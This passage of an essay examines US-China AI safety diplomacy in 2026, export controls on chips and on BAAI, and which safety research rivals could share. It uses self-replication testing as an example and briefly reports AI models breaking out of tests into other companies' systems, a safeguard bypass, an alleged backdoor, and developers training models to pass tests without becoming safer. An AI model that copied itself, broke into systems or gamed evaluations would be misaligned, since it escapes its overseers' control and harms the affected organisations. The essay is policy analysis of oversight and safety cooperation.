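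At the Washington summit the governments then set up a standing dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both governments' announcements, which promised another exchange by the end of November. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while China called it the "AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the American term. CBS News saw no major breakthroughs in the summit, although analysts said the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

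According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct way to alert each other to serious incidents. At the Brookings event in October, Kyle Chan, a China specialist there, had suggested starting with even less, by exchanging limited information about incidents, some of it already public.

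Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If both governments confirm the agreement, it would extend the 2024 statement well beyond nuclear weapons.

The Chinese account is less specific. In Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi says the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. The report mentions no agreement on military decisions. Neither account mentions a session of the new dialogue, so it's unclear whether the promised November exchange took place.

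### Did the scientists influence the governments?

It is tempting to put these events on one timeline and conclude that the scientists prepared the way. Mostly, the evidence doesn't support that.

The Geneva talks took place two months after the Beijing meeting, but Biden and Xi had already agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. So the Beijing statement can't have caused the Geneva talks, and at most it affected what officials said there.

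The nuclear statement of November 2024 has little to do with the IDAIS red lines, none of which concerns who decides to launch a weapon. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is a more plausible influence, because it covers AI in national security. But the United States had already adopted human control over nuclear launch decisions as policy in 2022. China's agreement was new, and the announcement gave no reason for it. Years of unofficial discussion may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but that is a guess.

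The incident channel of 2026 resembles what the scientists asked for in Venice two years earlier, but again there are simpler explanations than the scientists' influence. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems that July, which gave any government a reason to want a contact in the other capital. The governments also had other motives. Asia Times reported before the September summit that protecting intellectual property was near the top of the agenda, alongside the risks of frontier AI. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. And the talks ran through trade officials, who were not the officials most likely to read a statement on self-replicating AI.

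Better evidence would be an official who said where an idea came from, or a government text that borrowed distinctive wording from a joint statement. The organisers' accounts of the meetings from 2023 to 2025 do show that scientists met senior Chinese officials, in Beijing in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025, but they describe no similar session with senior American officials. In Venice the best-known political guest was Mary Robinson, who left office as president of Ireland in 1997. Having access on only one side is a serious weakness in an effort that is supposed to connect two governments.

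Access in Beijing is still worth having. Chan said that official dialogue needs a "green light from the top in China" before people there can really engage. Unofficial meetings can't give that approval, but they can ensure that some Chinese experts already know the subject and their foreign counterparts when it comes.

The influence on the participants themselves is easier to trace. Less than five months after the Ditchley meeting, Zhang repeated its comparison with nuclear safety budgets to a Chinese audience. His red lines in the Financial Times also overlap heavily with the Beijing list. These effects are small, but Zhang has said he got the budget comparison from the Ditchley meeting.

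The complaint in the essay from Tsinghua's security centre, that experts sign declarations and then watch the competition resume, has some support in the record since 2023. Companies have kept building more capable systems, and no government has adopted the Beijing lines as a package. As far as the conveners answer this complaint in the joint statements, they argue that safety can be a separate area of cooperation while the competition continues. They meant this when they called AI safety a "global public good" in Venice, something that benefits every country whoever pays for it. Bengio similarly argued after the Beijing meeting that the leading countries need to work together to understand and reduce the risks if they want the benefits.

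This is a reasonable answer for incident reports and testing methods, which a country can share without giving up much of its lead. It works less well for the red lines. A rule against systems that improve themselves without human approval would restrict research that developers hope will put them ahead, so safety and competition can't be separated there. Bessent drew the same distinction in November 2026, when he said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American labs must keep their technological lead.

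## Whether rivals can share safety research under chip controls

On 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, a new American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent had also been explaining what the new AI dialogue would do. American officials evidently see no contradiction between tightening the controls and talking about safety. Scientists may find it harder than officials do to cooperate under the controls, which affect the chips they use, the software they might exchange and, in BAAI's case, the institution they would work with.

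### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began its campaign to restrict China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, describes the aim as limiting the compute that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI models, civilian as well as military. BIS has changed the rules several times since, mostly to close gaps:

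- In November 2023, it began to require licences for advanced chips going to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operate. It confirmed in May 2026 that this still covered their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).
- In January 2025, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and controlled the weights of some AI models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.
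- In January 2026, it loosened one limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and weaker ones from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply.
- In November 2026, it turned to remote access.

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 would reach the threshold. Data centres already serving Chinese customers above that level have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand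 and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion.

The Department of Commerce's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* says that this much computing power could train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. Weapons and cyberattacks are also on the Beijing list of red lines. But the scientists in Beijing wanted to forbid these dangers no matter who builds the system, while the Commerce Department wants to keep the computing power away from particular users.

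### What the controls do to safety work

The most direct effect of the controls is that Chinese researchers, including those working on safety, have less computing power. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, point out that some safety research takes enormous resources because the models are so large. The November rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what shoppers and social media users see. Officials mentioned no such exemption for safety testing in their summary.

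A small Chinese team could stay under the threshold by itself, but the threshold seems to apply to the combined total for all of a data centre's Chinese customers. The team might therefore lose access because a bigger company uses the same site. It is hard to say how much testing this prevents, because a Chinese developer decides how to use its chips and might not use extra ones for safety. An exemption would also be hard to enforce, since a chip that can test a model can usually help train one.

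The controls also make people cautious about joint work. According to Bucknall and colleagues, academics who work with colleagues in a rival country may have to check those colleagues and their institutions against sanctions lists, and consult the US list of controlled goods and software. China has been American researchers' largest foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, when it overtook Britain. But those figures exclude 2023 and 2024 because the data are incomplete, so they can't show whether the chip controls, which began in late 2022, have reduced joint work.

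In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves. It ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, and it thought the worry was exaggerated.

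The government lifted the restrictions 18 days later. It also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The Anthropic order didn't single out China, so it also covered British and Canadian safety researchers. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, lawyers at Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed to check users' nationality. An organisation that has to consider such checks will probably hesitate over a joint project with Beijing.

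Trust has suffered on both sides. In *Foreign Policy* in August 2026, Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's centre for international security, described tit-for-tat measures. American officials considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba stopped its staff from using Claude. Xiao asked governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of the AI dialogue. The November rule took effect less than two weeks before the deadline for the next promised exchange.

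### BAAI on the Entity List

BAAI has been on the Entity List since 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), gives the same grounds for listing BAAI and Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology. Officials had determined that the two had acquired, or tried to acquire, American items "in support of China's military modernization", and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes.

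The notice contains no evidence for this and doesn't separate what BAAI did from what the company did. The legal standard is reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, which is well short of proof. A committee drawn from several government departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote, but must be unanimous to remove one.

Chen reported in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that BAAI called the listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. BAAI described itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution" and said it made its results openly available. It had released about 200 models, with nearly 600 million downloads. Cheng (2025) reported in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* that BAAI also cited its part in international dialogues on AI safety.

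BAAI's description of itself as "non-governmental" is hard to accept, because the city and district governments launched it. The rest of its reply doesn't rule out military work, because an institute can do such work while publishing its models and attending safety meetings. But BAAI was right about the damage to cooperation. A year earlier it had co-hosted the Beijing meeting of IDAIS, and few Chinese institutions had better contacts with Western safety researchers. The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) also predicted that the listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks.

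Under the listing, anyone who wants to supply BAAI with goods, software or technology covered by US export regulations, including some foreign-made items, needs a licence, which officials will refuse by default. The listing doesn't forbid Americans to meet BAAI's staff, speak at its conference or read its papers, and US export rules generally don't cover published research. Diffie, an American, spoke at the conference 15 months after the listing.

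Scientists who want to do more than talk could need a licence to share unpublished code or give detailed technical help. A university lawyer who isn't sure what requires a licence may advise against the whole project.

### What rivals could share

Even without export controls, an American official could object that sharing safety research strengthens a rival. Zhang's career offers some support for this objection. He was a founding member of Microsoft Research Asia, which Bucknall and colleagues describe as the most prominent American venture of its kind in Chinese AI software. They write that such ventures significantly boosted China's technology industry. In 2015, after Zhang had left, a team at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks, which greatly advanced AI everywhere. The laboratory's first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI.

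Safety research can make an AI model more useful, and therefore a better product or weapon. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers improves both its behavior and its usefulness.

Bucknall and colleagues take this objection seriously, although several of them, including Bengio and McGurk from IDAIS, favour cooperation. They assess joint research for four risks: it could advance dangerous AI abilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

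They apply these to four areas of research. *Verification* means ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. *Protocols* are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident. *Infrastructure* is shared software or computers, and *evaluations* are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Their verdicts are:

| Area | Advances AI abilities | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows harmful acts |
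|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for cooperation, but they don't advise rivals to avoid the other two. These conclusions are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't account for how much good each kind of work would do. That omission matters for protocols, which look safe largely because they record what both sides already know. The paper dates from April 2025, before models had broken out of tests and into other companies' systems, so rivals should probably now be more cautious about cooperating on tests of hacking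 ability.

Verification looks like the better choice, because it could help with Zhang's problem of how to inspect software. But inspectors in a data centre might learn how its owner protects it, and a country that helped write the checking software could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people to find flaws. They also mention the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Countries could likewise agree in advance on exactly what AI inspectors may examine.

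### An example: AI systems that copy themselves

The Beijing statement would forbid AI systems from copying themselves without explicit human approval and help. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory both want to test their models against this rule. Each puts a model in an isolated network, gives it an ordinary task and a route to a second computer, and checks whether it copies its own weights there and runs them. Bucknall and colleagues don't work through this case, but their criteria help decide what the laboratories could tell each other.

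Rivals could freely share a definition of self-replication without learning anything about how each other's models work. They would have to decide, for instance, whether a model breaks a rule against self-replication when it starts a second session of itself to divide up a job, or only when it moves its weights to a machine its operators don't control.

Agreeing on a threshold would reveal slightly more. The laboratories might decide that a model fails if it makes an unapproved copy even once in 1,000 attempts. If one laboratory insisted on a limit of one in ten, the other would suspect that the first laboratory's models were already making such copies fairly often. That would hint at how the models behave, but it wouldn't help anyone build a better one.

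How much a laboratory reveals by sharing test results depends on whether the model's weights are public. If the Chinese laboratory has released them, the Americans can download them and run the test themselves. A rival can learn something from an unreleased model's results about how capable it is and where its safeguards are weak. A simple pass or fail reveals less than a full record of the attempts, but it is also harder to believe. Researchers are working on audits that would let outsiders confirm a reported result, and these would be useful here.

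Sharing the test itself is riskier. A developer who has the tasks can train a model to pass them without making it safer. Someone who wanted a model that could copy itself could use the score to measure progress. The laboratories could exchange practice tasks and keep the real ones secret, or use a secure computing environment that keeps the test data private. Early trials suggest this is possible.

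Rivals should mostly keep the underlying test method to themselves. To find out whether a model *can* copy itself, testers try to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they use may also improve the model at other things. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" is useful in testing, but it also improves performance on many ordinary tasks. Testers might also need to know how to break into a second computer so the model can be copied there, and no government would want to give that knowledge to a rival.

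Bucknall and colleagues suggest, however, that a state could share a method for *preventing* copying if doing so lowered the risk for everyone and gave away no secrets. The United States did something similar in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

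American law makes the test especially awkward to share. Export controls are unlikely to matter if the laboratories publish a definition and a threshold, but the actual test tasks must stay secret to be useful. If the Chinese partner were BAAI, an American who sent the tasks privately would probably need a licence, and officials would review the application with a presumption of refusal.

### Competition first, or talks anyway

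Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued for putting competition first when his department placed trade restrictions on BAAI. He said the United States would not let adversaries "exploit American technology to bolster their own militaries", as *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reported. His argument is serious because chips and AI models are useful for almost anything, so a supplier has little chance of confirming that a Chinese buyer will use them only for peaceful work. If the supplier is wrong, it can't take the knowledge back. But Lutnick was talking about supplying technology, and his argument doesn't show that a jointly written definition of self-copying would help the Chinese army.

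Some former American officials also want talks for national security reasons. Jeannette Chu, who was the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said in July 2026 that talking gives the United States "visibility into where China is going", according to Chow. She added that a country that shuts itself out can't understand the other side's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them. This argument may persuade people in Washington, but it is unlikely to reassure Chinese scientists deciding how openly to speak.

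Xiao's case rests more on shared danger. In May 2026, Xiao argued in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that neither country would benefit if small groups could use AI to make biological weapons, and that Washington should not view every part of AI governance as a matter of containment. The later *Foreign Policy* article called for meetings online or in third countries, where researchers could disagree openly without fearing for their future travel or their employers. It also mildly criticized Beijing for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the official dialogue.

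Xiao's best example is the Hugging Face break-in, which defenders reportedly contained with help from an open model made by Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu. It shows that Chinese technology can help protect an American company. But the defenders could use the model because Z.ai had released it to everyone, so the incident is better evidence for open models than for government talks.

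Some of these disagreements are about facts, such as whether BAAI built models for the Chinese military. The US government could publish more of what it knows about that. People also disagree about whether the controls work. Xiao wrote that Silicon Valley was shocked by how close Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had come to the American frontier. A defender of the controls could reply that it would have come closer with more chips, or that Moonshot had copied abilities from American models, as some people in Washington suspected. Another factual question is how much a shared test helps a developer improve a dangerous ability, which researchers could measure by experiment.

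Even with better evidence, officials could disagree about whether to run a joint test. Two of them could agree on how much it would help China and how much it would reduce the chance of an AI system escaping control, but one might fear a Chinese lead more than a loss of control, and the other might not. Zhang puts human survival above national interests. An official might accept that principle and still keep the chip controls if they think Chinese military AI could threaten Americans' survival.
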